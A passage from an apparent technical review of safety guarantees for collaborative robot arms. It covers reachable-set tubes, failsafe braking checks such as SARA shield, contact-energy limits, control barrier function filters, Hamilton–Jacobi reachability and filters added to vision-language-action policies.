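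*Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (2024), by several of ARMOUR's developers, applies conformal prediction to the arm's reachable sets. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the gripper's possible positions and speeds into a finite grid. For each cell and command, it computes every cell the gripper could reach under any allowed disturbance. It then works backwards from the goal and keeps only the commands that lead to safe cells in every case.

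In simulation, this method reached every goal without a violation. A conventional planner followed by a tracking controller reached 76% of the goals and violated the safety constraint in 10% of runs. Looking up a command in the table takes about 0.05 milliseconds, although the table is valid only for one arrangement of obstacles. A second version recomputes it as the scene changes. Narendra and colleagues also report no violations when they tested the table on a real Franka arm, with five trials in each of five scenes. But the proof covers only the gripper and its tool, so the elbow could still hit the worker. In that respect, ARMOUR's guarantee is more useful at a shared bench.

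### How the assumptions break

The proof for one direction assumes that the controller can always correct at the speed λe. This speed equals W at the edge of the tube, so the motors need that much in reserve beyond what the plan requires. Suppose the arm can correct at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The tube still holds if W is 0.1 metres per second. But if the heavy part pushes the gripper off its path at a steady 0.3 metres per second, the error keeps growing by 10 centimetres every second. ARMOUR prevents this by rejecting plans that might need too much torque.

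Many proofs assume that a motor can act directly against every disturbance. *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. But at the bench, a long part may slip 2 centimetres in the gripper while every joint follows its plan exactly. The joint sensors register no error, so the controller corrects nothing, even though the end of the part may be outside the tube. A rocking bench has a similar effect. The designer has to add such movements to the tube separately or measure the position of the part.

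**Delay.** If the controller acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old, the error has changed in the meantime. Treating that change as an extra disturbance gives the bound

|e| ≤ (W/λ) × (1 + λτ)/(1 − λτ)

for an arm that starts on its path, as long as λτ is below 1. With the original values, a delay of 10 milliseconds widens the tube from 1 to 1.2 centimetres, and a delay of 50 milliseconds widens it to 3. A stronger correction helps only up to a point, because it also amplifies the effect of the delay. With a 10 millisecond delay, the best choice of λ is about 41 per second, and even then this bound stays at about 6 millimetres.

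Delay can also affect the shape of the path. *MR-MPCC* (2026) notes that a controller that follows a timed plan can stay on schedule while drifting away from the path. Controllers that penalise lateness and distance from the path separately reduce this drift.

ARMOUR's proof assumes that the torque changes continuously, but the real arm holds each torque for about a millisecond. Michaux and colleagues acknowledge that the error bound still has to be proved for this case. In the one-direction model with λ = 5, a one-millisecond delay widens the tube by only 1%, but ARMOUR's full controller is more complicated, so this is a rough guide at best. The disturbance can also change while the torque is held. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff prove that a model which keeps the disturbance constant during each interval can underestimate the reachable set. In an arm that vibrates, for instance, a push that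 reverses at the right moment can have more effect than a steady one.

A tube computed for free motion does not account for contact. If the steel fixture blocks an arm that should be moving at 0.25 metres per second, the error passes 1 centimetre after 40 milliseconds and reaches 5 centimetres after 200. If a hand is in the way, the tracking controller responds as it would to any disturbance, pushing harder as the error grows. It can therefore exceed the contact limits unless something else limits its force.

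The tube provides an alarm. Once the starting error has died away, a measured error larger than W/λ proves that an assumption has failed, so the arm can stop.

Narendra and colleagues set the disturbance bound W from errors recorded during representative motions, plus some margin, and describe their hardware trials as evidence that W was large enough in that setup. A new task may produce larger disturbances. If the true disturbance is 50% larger than W, the tube needs to be 50% wider. A brief violation has a smaller effect. If the disturbance w jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second for 20 milliseconds, the error exceeds its bound by at most 8 millimetres and then shrinks again.

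*Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) adjusts the margins while the arm runs, widening them when the arm departs from its predicted motion. In 50 paired simulations of a two-joint arm with wrong masses, slow actuators and noisy sensors, this improved safety and progress towards the goal. But the margins widen only after an error appears, which may be too late for the first heavy part. Measuring W properly on the physical arm takes separate experiments.

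### Why not choose a very large W?

A larger W covers more disturbances, so any motion that passes the check is safer, but fewer motions pass. Suppose the gripper and its part are 8 centimetres wide and have to go through a 12 centimetre gap between the fixture and the tray. That leaves 2 centimetres on each side, which is enough if W is at most 0.2 metres per second. If the engineer chooses 0.3 to be safe, the tube no longer fits and the arm stays where it is.

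A large W can also use up the motors' torque reserve. In one comparison in the experiments by Zhang, Zhou and Vasudevan, the initial mass interval was not narrowed. Although the interval was correct, the arm failed with the heaviest dumbbell in both stacking tasks and hit an obstacle in the third task. The controller probably commanded more torque than the motors could supply. The arm was following a preset path that ARMOUR's planner had not checked, so these failures do not contradict ARMOUR's guarantee. The planner would have rejected any motion for which it could not guarantee enough torque.

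Slowing down helps when most of the disturbance comes from the motion. In the method of Wullt and colleagues, a slow plan has a narrower tube and may fit through a gap that a fast one does not. But slowing down can't reduce the part of the error that remains at rest. If the arm could be holding either 1 kilogram or 4, the tube has to allow for that difference even when the arm stands still. Weighing the part, or sorting the tray so that each compartment holds parts of similar weight, would then narrow the tube more than slowing down could.

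## Checking each motion against a stop held in reserve

A computer can check a motion before the arm makes it, using a tube around the arm and a growing ball around each of the worker's hands. But it can't approve a whole handover in advance, because within two seconds the worker could be anywhere near the bench. Instead, it usually checks only the next few milliseconds of motion and the complete stop that would follow. The arm may move only if both are safe, so it always has a checked stop in reserve, called a *failsafe trajectory*.

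### One control cycle

Thumm and colleagues use this method in SARA shield. In each control cycle, the software

1. takes the next short piece of the motion that the controller intends,
2. appends a braking manoeuvre that begins where this piece ends,
3. computes the space that the arm and each part of the worker's body could occupy until the arm has stopped, and
4. carries out the new piece if the whole plan is safe, or otherwise continues with the last plan that passed, which means braking.

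The intended motion can come from any source, including a program the worker has just corrected. In the example settings of *SARA shield*, the public code from the developers' research group in Munich (TUMcps), a cycle lasts 4 milliseconds.

The check itself takes time. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff (2017), in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, therefore check each plan while the arm is still carrying out the piece before it. Their arm also brakes without leaving its planned path. A parameter s marks the position along the path, and ξ(s) gives the joint angles there. Normally s advances at a rate ṡ of one unit per second. To stop, the software lowers this rate to zero, and the arm passes through the same positions more and more slowly. The acceleration of a joint is then

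q̈ = ξ″(s) × ṡ² + ξ′(s) × s̈

The first term is the acceleration the joint needs to follow the bends in the path, and the second is the acceleration from braking. Together they must stay within the joint's limit. If a joint can accelerate at 10 radians per second squared and a bend uses 4, only 6 remain for braking. From a joint speed of 1.5 radians per second, the stop then takes 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds where the joint was moving steadily.

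A failed check usually slows the arm a little without stopping it. Suppose the example arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a resting hand 0.94 metres away, and the separation formula requires 0.95 metres. The check fails, so the arm starts to brake. Two cycles later it is moving at 0.973 metres per second and needs a separation of 0.927 metres. The hand is still 0.932 metres away, so the check passes again. Beckert and colleagues saw this pattern on a real arm, where the result of the check alternated rapidly between safe and unsafe and slowed the arm just enough to keep the two regions apart. The motion stayed smooth because only the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) switched back and forth.

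Frequent checks also let the arm work closer to people. A learned controller might choose a new action only five times a second. If the software approved each action as a whole, braking might not begin for 0.2 seconds. At a combined approach speed of 2.6 metres per second, that delay would add 0.52 metres to the separation distance. Checking every 4 milliseconds adds about 1 centimetre.

### Why the arm stays safe

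The proof uses induction over the control cycles to show that the arm starts every cycle with a plan that begins at its current state, has passed the check and ends at a standstill.

The arm starts at rest, and its plan is to stay there. Now suppose that at the start of some cycle, the arm has a checked plan that ends at a standstill. It carries out the first piece of this plan while the computer checks a new plan that begins where that piece ends and also ends at a standstill. If the new plan passes, the arm adopts it. If the new plan fails, or the computer does not finish in time, the arm keeps the rest of the old plan, which has already passed and still ends at a standstill. Either way, the arm has such a plan for the next cycle. Once the old plan runs out, the arm stays still. The arm therefore makes only motions that have passed the check.

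An earlier check of the reserve stop stays valid because it covered every place the worker could get to before the arm stopped. As long as the worker and the sensors stay within their assumed limits, new measurements can rule out some of these places but can't add any. A check based on a learned forecast can become invalid, because the next camera image may show the worker's hand outside the forecast ball, and then the reserve stop may no longer be safe.

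The proof assumes that a stopped robot is safe. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a benchmark for robots that learn to work with people, states the matching condition that the robot must start in an "invariably safe state". Thumm and colleagues count a fully stopped arm as such a state, in line with the separation monitoring rules in ISO 10218-1.

Treating a stopped robot as safe is reasonable for an arm that always stops before anyone touches it. If the safety argument permits contact, the arm may come to rest with a worker's hand between the gripper and a fixture. An energy limit covers only the impact, so something else has to limit the force the arm keeps applying. Some robots, such as those that balance on two legs, can't safely freeze.

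### Earlier failsafe planners

Beckert and colleagues credit the principle to Petti and Fraichard, who in 2005 proposed short plans that provably avoid every state from which a collision is inevitable. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) explains why such plans for mobile robots need a braking manoeuvre. A plan that is safe for one second offers no protection afterwards, so if the robot has not found another safe plan by its deadline, it must brake to stay safe.

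*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (Holmes, Kousik and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to robot arms with ARMTD, the predecessor of ARMOUR. In each plan, every joint accelerates at a constant rate for a set period, then brakes at a constant rate until it stops. For example, a joint that starts at 0.5 radians per second and accelerates at 0.4 radians per second squared for half a second reaches 0.7 radians per second. To stop in another half second, it must brake at 1.4 radians per second squared. The joint turns about 27 degrees over the whole plan.

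Holmes and colleagues compute in advance which angles each joint could reach, for every allowed starting speed and acceleration. While the arm moves, the software combines these sets of angles into the space the whole arm could sweep through, and works out which accelerations might cause a collision. An optimiser then chooses from the rest. Holmes and colleagues prove that any plan it finds avoids collisions until the arm has stopped. If the optimiser finds no plan in time, the arm completes its previous one, including the stop.

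ARMTD chooses among many motions, so it can steer around an obstacle, whereas SARA shield only slows the arm along its intended path. But ARMTD assumes that obstacles stand still and that their size and position are known. It also leaves out tracking error, on the grounds that existing controllers keep each joint within about 0.01 radians of its planned angle in the absence of disturbances. An error of 0.01 radians at one joint shifts a point 0.8 metres from that joint by 8 millimetres, and a heavy part in the gripper could make the error much larger. ARMOUR later added a tube around the planned motion to account for tracking error.

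Beckert and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that people can move faster than the standard assumes. Their planner checks every plan against two criteria. If a person moves at up to 1.6 metres per second, the arm must stop before contact. For any movement that people make around robots, including faster ones, the arm must slow below a chosen speed, such as 0.25 metres per second, before contact.

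Beckert and colleagues first tested the stopping requirement alone on a six-joint arm, under each of the two assumptions about human movement, and then tested both criteria together. When the arm had to stop before even the fastest human movement could reach it, people had to stand two to three metres away to avoid hindering it. When the arm had to allow only for movement up to 1.6 metres per second, it worked well until someone moved faster. In some of those cases, they could not clearly tell whether the arm had stopped before the person could reach it. With both criteria, the arm mostly worked as it did under that speed limit, but slowed down further when someone stood close.

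At the bench, the second criterion would cover the snatch at 2.5 metres per second. The example arm would need 1.11 metres of separation to slow from 1 to 0.25 metres per second in time, and 1.31 metres to stop completely. But 0.25 metres per second is still too fast for a sharp edge that could clamp a hand. *Human-Robot Gym* describes an earlier version of SARA shield that avoided this problem by slowing the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. At that speed, a 4.261 kg arm has about 0.00005 joules of kinetic energy, roughly nine thousand times less than the limit for blunt contact with a hand. Much of that caution is unnecessary, so the current version limits energy instead.

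### Which contacts SARA shield allows

SARA shield divides each plan into short intervals. In each interval, it compares every link of the arm with every part of the worker's body. A link and a body part pass if

- they cannot touch,
- they could touch, but the link cannot clamp the body part and its energy is below the limit for free contact, or
- the link could clamp the body part, but its energy is below the limit for clamping.

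The energy limits come from the earlier table. The gripper's limit depends on the shape of the tool. The software uses the blunt-contact limit for the other links, since most collaborative arms have no sharp edges there.

Where the gap is narrow enough to trap a hand, the software checks whether any point on the link could be moving towards the fixture. It takes the direction n that points straight out from the fixture towards the link. If one end of the link has velocity v₁ and the link rotates with angular velocity ω, every point on it moves away from the fixture at a speed of at least

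n · v₁ − l × |n × ω|

where l is the largest distance from that end to any other point on the link. The subtracted term is the most that the rotation can take away. Suppose that l is 0.4 metres, the end is backing away at 0.3 metres per second, and the link is turning about an axis parallel to the fixture's surface. At 0.5 radians per second, every point moves away at 0.1 metres per second or more, so the link can't clamp anything. At 1 radian per second, the far end could be approaching at 0.1 metres per second, and the stricter limit applies.

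These speeds can change within an interval, so the software subtracts further terms for acceleration, jerk and tracking error. If the arm could trap two body parts together, the software treats them as one part with their combined thickness and applies the lower of their energy limits.

To calculate the energy of a contact, the software treats every joint beyond the contacted link as stationary. If only the last joint of a six-joint arm is turning, the software therefore calculates zero energy for a collision with any of the first five links.

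The calculation includes all the remaining motion, even if the arm is moving sideways or away from the worker. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) limits only the energy of motion towards an expected contact. In experiments on a robot arm with the same energy budget, this allowed about four times the peak speed. This approach would let the arm at the bench pull back quickly from a hand. But it requires knowing which direction the contact will come from, and the worker may reach in from any side.

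### Energy between the ends of an interval

The energy check is less thorough than the clamping check. SARA shield calculates the energy at the start and end of each interval and requires both values to be below the limit, but adds nothing to account for a possible peak in between. Such a peak could occur even during braking, because some points on an arm can speed up while the arm slows down along its path. Beckert and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that every point slows down steadily.

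Suppose that a 4.261 kg arm is moving at 0.48 metres per second at both ends of an interval. Its kinetic energy at those points, once rounded, is just within the limit of 0.49 joules. In between, its acceleration falls at a constant rate from 5 to −5 metres per second squared. If the interval lasts 4 milliseconds, the speed peaks at 0.485 metres per second, and the energy peaks 2% above its value at the ends. Thumm and colleagues also permit longer intervals to save computing time. Over 20 milliseconds, the same change in acceleration would raise the energy by 11%.

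A correction like the one in the clamping check would close this gap. If K is the most sharply that the curve of energy against time can bend downwards, the peak is at most

K × Δt² / 8

above the higher of the two ends, where Δt is the length of the interval. Without this term, the check does not prove that the energy stays below the limit at every moment, although at 4 milliseconds a margin of a few percent would probably be enough. Errors in the arm's speed can matter more. If the arm moves at 0.58 metres per second when the plan says 0.48, which is within ARMOUR's error bound at 0.8 metres from a joint, it carries 46% more energy.

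### Evidence from impact tests

Thumm and colleagues tested the energy limits by driving the arm into a pendulum. They used five limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with five collisions for each combination except the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit. The height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum received. For example, 0.7 joules lifts a 5.1 kg pendulum by 1.4 centimetres. The pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit.

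The energy the pendulum receives is a lower bound on the arm's energy, but the safety claim needs an upper bound. The pendulum can't receive more energy than the arm puts into the collision, but the arm may keep some, and some goes into heat and vibration. They are therefore wrong to argue from the conservation of energy that the arm cannot have had more energy than the pendulum received.

For a simple collision, the share of the energy that reaches the pendulum is

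(1 + e)² × mR × mP / (mR + mP)²

where mR is the arm's reflected mass, mP is the pendulum's mass, and e is the speed at which the two separate divided by the speed at which they met. With the lightest pendulum, only 66% of the energy gets through even if the collision is perfectly elastic (e = 1). With equal masses and an e of 0.5, the share is 56%, so an arm carrying 1.24 joules would appear to have just 0.7.

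At higher speeds, the pendulum's energy was well below the limit, which Thumm and colleagues suggest may be because the collisions were off-centre or not fully elastic. The test could have revealed an arm far over its limit, but it could easily have missed one moderately over it.

The force tests described earlier are better evidence, because the device measured the quantity that the standard limits. In the clamping trials, however, the researchers set the person's position manually. The trials therefore tested whether the arm slows down enough once the software has the hand's position, but not whether the sensors would detect the hand in time.

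*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses the same energy limits as SARA shield to assess recorded motion from a factory robot. The robot's peak energy in the zone where it slows down for people was 0.295 joules, which is below the limits for blunt contact with the hands, arms and torso but nearly three times the 0.11 joules allowed for the face. The robot worked at heights below 1.2 metres, which made contact with the face unlikely, but this would not protect someone who bent down beside it. Recorded motion can't show that the next motion will be within the limits, so an arm that keeps learning would still need a check in every cycle.

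### How much work the arm gets done

Thumm and colleagues compared SARA shield with two kinds of speed and separation monitoring, using 30 recorded trials from six people. One kind stopped the arm whenever someone was inside a fixed zone. The other, dynamic kind adjusted the separation distance to the movements of the arm and the person. An efficiency of 100% means the safety system did not slow the arm. The last column gives the time each system would need for a job that takes 10 seconds without one, assuming efficiency is proportional to average speed.

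| Method | Efficiency | Time for a 10-second job |
|---|---|---|
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 10.8 s |
| Dynamic separation monitoring | 59.2% | 16.9 s |
| Fixed zone | 6.8% | 147 s |

A fixed zone is impractical for an arm that shares a bench with a worker, because the worker is nearly always inside it. In a run on a real robot, SARA shield reached 93.7%, against 55.9% for dynamic separation monitoring, so the recorded trials do not seem to have exaggerated SARA shield's advantage.

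Most of this advantage probably comes from allowing contact at all. TUMcps more recently report that SARA shield completes collaborative tasks 15.9% faster than the best competing method, whereas the efficiencies in the table would make it 56% faster than dynamic separation monitoring. The best competing method presumably allows contact too, so 15.9% would be the better estimate of the speedup from SARA shield's own methods.

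The people in the recorded trials moved beside a stopped robot. Testing every method on the same recorded movements makes the comparison fair, but people may behave differently next to a moving arm. Separation monitoring would do better than it did here if they kept further away from the arm, and worse if they grew used to gentle contact and reached in more often.

### What an installer has to fill in

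TUMcps turns most of SARA shield's assumptions into settings. Whoever installs the arm at the bench has to find a value for each setting, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those values.

| Assumption | Setting | How it could fail at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors locate the worker with bounded error and delay | Largest position error, velocity error and delay | The camera image arrives late |
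| No body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s | Top speed of each joint of the body | The worker snatches at a falling part |
| The arm follows its plan with bounded error | A margin around every link | The part is heavier than expected |
| The software knows the surroundings | A list of fixed objects | Someone leaves a toolbox on the bench |
| The software knows the shape of the tool | Blunt, wedge, edge or sheet | The gripper picks up a part with a sharp corner |
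| The worker does not move into a harmful contact | None | The worker reaches quickly for a part |

An example command in the documentation sets the margin around each link to 0.02, presumably in metres. A 2 centimetre margin would cover the 1 centimetre tube from the one-direction example, but not the 3 centimetre tube caused by the heavy part. For the tool's shape, the safe choice is to assume the sharpest part in the tray, even if the arm rarely picks it up.

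The last assumption in the table is in tension with the speed limit. When SARA shield predicts where the worker could be, it assumes that a hand can move at 1.6 metres per second in any direction, including straight at the arm. But when it calculates the energy of the contact, it leaves out the hand's speed and assumes that the arm and the hand approach each other no faster than the arm is moving.

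A blunt gripper leaves some margin for the hand's own movement. SARA shield limits the example arm to 0.48 metres per second, and a free hand can take a blunt impact at 1.37, so the hand could move towards the arm at nearly 0.9 metres per second without exceeding the tissue's limit. If the hand moved towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the tissue would have to absorb 1.1 joules, more than twice its limit.

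A sharp edge leaves no safety margin. The limit of 0.375 joules for a free hand allows the arm to move at 0.42 metres per second. If the hand moves towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the impact is as severe as one at 23 times the permitted energy. Stopping the arm would only reduce this to about 15 times. In a handover, the worker is supposed to reach towards the gripper, so the assumption that the hand isn't moving towards the arm is likely to fail eventually. Covering the edge, or turning it away before the worker reaches in, would do more to prevent a cut than any check on the arm's speed.

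## Barrier functions and other filters on a robot's commands

A braking-based check can slow the arm along its path but can't steer it around a hand. A *safety filter* passes a controller's safe commands and changes unsafe ones, for instance to turn the arm aside. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set. The filter limits how fast h can decrease.

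### The barrier condition

For the arm at the bench, h could be the distance between the gripper and the steel fixture, minus a margin. The safe set then contains every state with h ≥ 0. The filter accepts only commands for which

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α limits how quickly the arm may use up the remaining distance. If α is 4 per second, the gripper may approach the boundary at up to 1 metre per second from 25 centimetres away and up to 0.2 metres per second from 5 centimetres away, and it may not advance any further once it reaches the boundary.

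To see why the gripper never crosses the boundary, multiply h by exp(αt). The product changes at the rate (ḣ + αh) × exp(αt), which is never negative if the condition holds. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, so

h(t) ≥ h(0) × exp(−αt)

If h starts at zero or above, it stays there, which makes the safe set an invariant set.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when h does not decrease on that boundary. A controller that followed only this rule could drive the gripper at full speed up to the boundary and would then have to stop it instantly. Some later methods did not let h decrease anywhere, so the gripper could never have moved closer to the fixture. The barrier condition lies between these extremes. It is also no stricter than necessary,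 since Ames and colleagues show that any bounded set a controller can keep safe satisfies a condition of this kind, with a suitable increasing function of h in place of αh.

The condition also brings the arm back after a violation. If a knock pushes the gripper 2 centimetres past the boundary, h is −0.02, and the gripper has to move back at 8 centimetres per second or more.

### The smallest change to a command

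For most robots, ḣ depends linearly on the command u. In each control cycle, the filter can therefore solve a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x)

where u₀ is the command from the task controller. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds or less. If u₀ already meets the condition, the solution is u₀ itself. Otherwise, the filter removes just enough of the motion towards the boundary. Suppose that the gripper is 5 centimetres from the boundary and the learned controller commands 0.3 metres per second towards the fixture and 0.4 along it. The filter reduces the first speed to 0.2 and leaves the second alone.

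As with the braking-based check, u₀ can come from any program. One quadratic program can include several barrier functions, with a constraint for the fixture, one for each hand and one for each joint limit.

### Two ways to allow for disturbance

The proof assumes that the arm moves exactly as commanded. Suppose instead that a disturbance can push it towards the boundary at up to W metres per second. One remedy is to subtract this bound in advance and accept only commands for which the model predicts

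ḣ ≥ −αh + W

The real ḣ is then still at least −αh, so h stays non-negative.

The alternative is to keep the original condition and accept a slightly larger safe set. The real rate then satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh − W. Once h has fallen to −W/α, the right-hand side is zero and h can't fall any further, so the arm always satisfies

h ≥ −W/α

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls a set *input-to-state safe* if it has such a slightly larger invariant set around it. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also requires the larger set to shrink back to the original one when there is no disturbance.

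With α = 4 per second and an error of 0.1 metres per second, the gripper can intrude by 0.1/4 = 0.025 metres, or 2.5 centimetres. This is the formula for the width of a tube, with α in place of λ. Both remedies require 2.5 centimetres of extra clearance here, because subtracting W has the same effect as moving the boundary that much farther from the fixture, and an engineer who accepts the intrusion has to widen the margin by the same amount.

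Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, combine the remedies on a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall. In the one-direction example, their condition would be

ḣ ≥ −αh + 1/ε

where the designer chooses ε. If ε is 10, the filter subtracts 0.1 metres per second, which fully covers an error of that size. If ε is 30, it subtracts only 0.033, and the same error permits an intrusion of about 1.7 centimetres.

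In simulation, Lee and colleagues made the robot's links 20% heavier than in its controller's model and commanded hand movements that would hit its torso. An ordinary barrier filter prevented only about half of the collisions, whatever the value of α. With ε = 10, their filter prevented all of them for α up to 30 per second. Above that, commands near the boundary began to jitter and collisions returned. In theory, raising α shrinks the intrusion, but only if the robot can follow commands that change more abruptly.

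These are measured rates. The proof requires a bound on the disturbance, but Lee and colleagues set α and ε by a rule of thumb, starting low and raising them until the robot performs well enough. Their proof therefore shows that the intrusion is limited but doesn't give the limit in centimetres. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also allows for the inner controller's tracking error, and places the barriers some distance inside the physical wall and ceiling.

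### Why a person is not a disturbance

An engineer could also treat the motion of the worker's hand as part of W. At 1.6 metres per second, the permitted intrusion would be 1.6/4 = 0.4 metres, so a margin of a few centimetres around the hand would be far too small. Even the 0.4 metre bound holds only if the arm can back away at 1.6 metres per second, as the condition requires when h is −0.4.

Subtracting the 1.6 metres per second in advance would prevent the intrusion, but the arm could then never approach within 40 centimetres of the boundary around a hand, even a hand that was moving away. The filter needs to know what the hand is doing. If the hand approaches at speed vh and the arm at speed vr, then ḣ = −vr − vh, and the condition becomes

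vr ≤ αh − vh

When the arm is half a metre from the boundary, it may approach a resting hand at up to 2 metres per second. If the hand is moving towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm may approach at only 0.4 metres per second. At 25 centimetres, the arm would have to retreat from the moving hand at 0.6 metres per second.

Lee and colleagues include such a term, using a standard estimator to track the obstacle's velocity. But the estimate is out of date as soon as the person speeds up or turns. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, allow for this on a wheeled robot. They assume that the error in a pedestrian's velocity is random and larger along the direction of walking than across it, and they lower h by a multiple of the resulting uncertainty. They describe this as a margin, not a probabilistic guarantee.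 They also train a neural network to imitate the filter from camera images alone, but the filter's proof does not carry over to the network.

Hands change speed much faster than pedestrians do, so a worst-case guarantee at the bench can't rely on measured velocity alone. The definition of h also matters. If h is simply the distance to the worker, a worker who walks up to a stationary arm makes h negative, and the filter may command a sudden retreat even though the worker was in no danger. Under speed and separation monitoring, the harm is contact with a *moving* arm, so the arm only has to stop in time. At 40 centimetres from a hand, the separation formula still allows the example arm to move at 0.29 metres per second, whereas the filter that subtracts 1.6 metres per second would already hold it back.

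### The largest safe set

So far the designer has had to guess a suitable h. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes one by treating safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the arm safe and the disturbance tries to make it fail. Let l(x) be the present margin, such as the distance to the fixture. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can. In discrete time, with f giving the next state as before, it satisfies

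V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The value of a state is therefore the smaller of its current margin and the value of the next state, assuming the controller picks the best command and the worst disturbance for that command follows. The Hamilton–Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this rule.

The controller can keep the robot safe under every allowed disturbance if V is zero or above, but if V is negative, some allowed disturbance can force the robot into an unsafe state whatever the controller does. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest safe set, and no filter can enlarge it without a tighter disturbance bound.

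One case is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the gripper is moving straight at the fixture at speed v, from a distance s. The example arm can brake at 3.33 metres per second squared, but a heavy part may reduce this by up to 0.5. The controller's best move is to brake fully, and the worst disturbance reduces the braking throughout, so

V = s − v² / (2 × (3.33 − 0.5))

Under the game solution, an arm moving at 1 metre per second is safe at 17.6 centimetres or more. The barrier condition with h = s and α = 4 requires 25 centimetres at that speed, even without a heavy part, so the game solution lets the arm work about 7 centimetres closer.

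Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to calculate V on a grid of states. As with FaSTrack, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial, describes direct use of the method as intractable in most cases. At 100 grid points per variable and 4 bytes per point, five variables need 40 gigabytes of memory and six need 4 terabytes. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Representing the position and velocity of one hand takes six variables, in addition to those for the arm.

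In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016), Chen, Herbert and Tomlin simplify the problem by treating some state variables as disturbances. For an arm, this could mean computing the elbow's safe set as if the shoulder could move in any way within its limits. With 100 points per variable, splitting a four-variable grid into two two-variable grids would reduce the total from 100 million points to 20,000. Chen et al. prove that the approximation errs on the safe side, but it also guards against shoulder movements that would never happen, so the arm has less room to move.

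*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. But each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100, so a computer 100 times as fast can handle only about one more variable.

### What neural networks gain and give up

A neural network can learn an approximation of V without a grid. DeepReach, the best-known method of this kind, makes Hamilton–Jacobi calculations possible for systems with many more variables, but without a proof that the learned V is right at every state. If the network returns a value of 1 centimetre where the true value is −1 centimetre, the filter may let the arm into a state from which it can't avoid a collision.

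A bound on the network's error would repair part of the proof. If the network never overestimates V by more than 2 centimetres, every state it values at 2 centimetres or more is safe. The filter would still have to find the right command in each of those states. Somebody would also have to establish the bound for all states, since testing a random sample gives only a probability.

Learned barriers can also fail when the scene changes. In *Sim2CBF*, Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared filters on a simulated car that steered past obstacles using camera images. Without a filter, the car got past safely in 45% of 100 trials. A learned barrier raised this to 100% and changed the commands less than any other filter. Their own filter, which predicts a backup manoeuvre in every cycle instead of using a learned barrier, reached 95%. They then replaced the two obstacles with one and updated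 the prediction model, but did not retrain the barrier. The learned barrier's success rate fell to 11%, compared with 94% for their filter. A barrier learned at the bench could fail in a similar way if the steel fixture were later moved.

Large networks may also be too slow to filter commands in real time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a learned value function to enforce constraints that a person states in words. One configuration of the filter took more than 200 milliseconds per control step, when only 50 were available. The simulation was paused while the filter ran, but a real worker would keep moving during that time.

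### Filters on vision-language-action policies

A *vision-language-action policy* is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. These policies can carry out many tasks, but in cluttered scenes they often hit objects unrelated to the task. In 2026, several groups added barrier filters to these policies without retraining the policies themselves.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protects a moving object from a robot arm working nearby. The filter places five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm and keeps each of them away from a sixth ellipsoid around the object. Many earlier filters guarded only the gripper, so the forearm could still knock over a glass. A vision-language model identifies the object at the start, and a colour and depth camera supplies its shape and position.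 The software then tracks the object's motion in the image and shifts the sixth ellipsoid every fifth control step.

The simulated tests included 624 episodes for each of six patterns of hazard motion, one of which was a stationary hazard. The tests on a real SO-101 arm included four episodes for each of four tabletop tasks.

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: hazard disturbed | 65.6% | 27.3% |
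| Simulation: arm touched the hazard | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Simulation: task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Simulation: task completed, hazard undisturbed | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real arm: arm touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real arm: task completed | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter reduced collisions. On the real arm, with only 16 episodes in each group, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the episodes were independent. But with the filter on, the arm still touched the hazard in about one episode in five.

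All of these figures are measured rates. There is also a proof, but it assumes a stationary hazard, exact knowledge of the hazard's shape and the arm's state, and commands that change continuously. Agarwal states that the deployed system meets none of these conditions exactly, and treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

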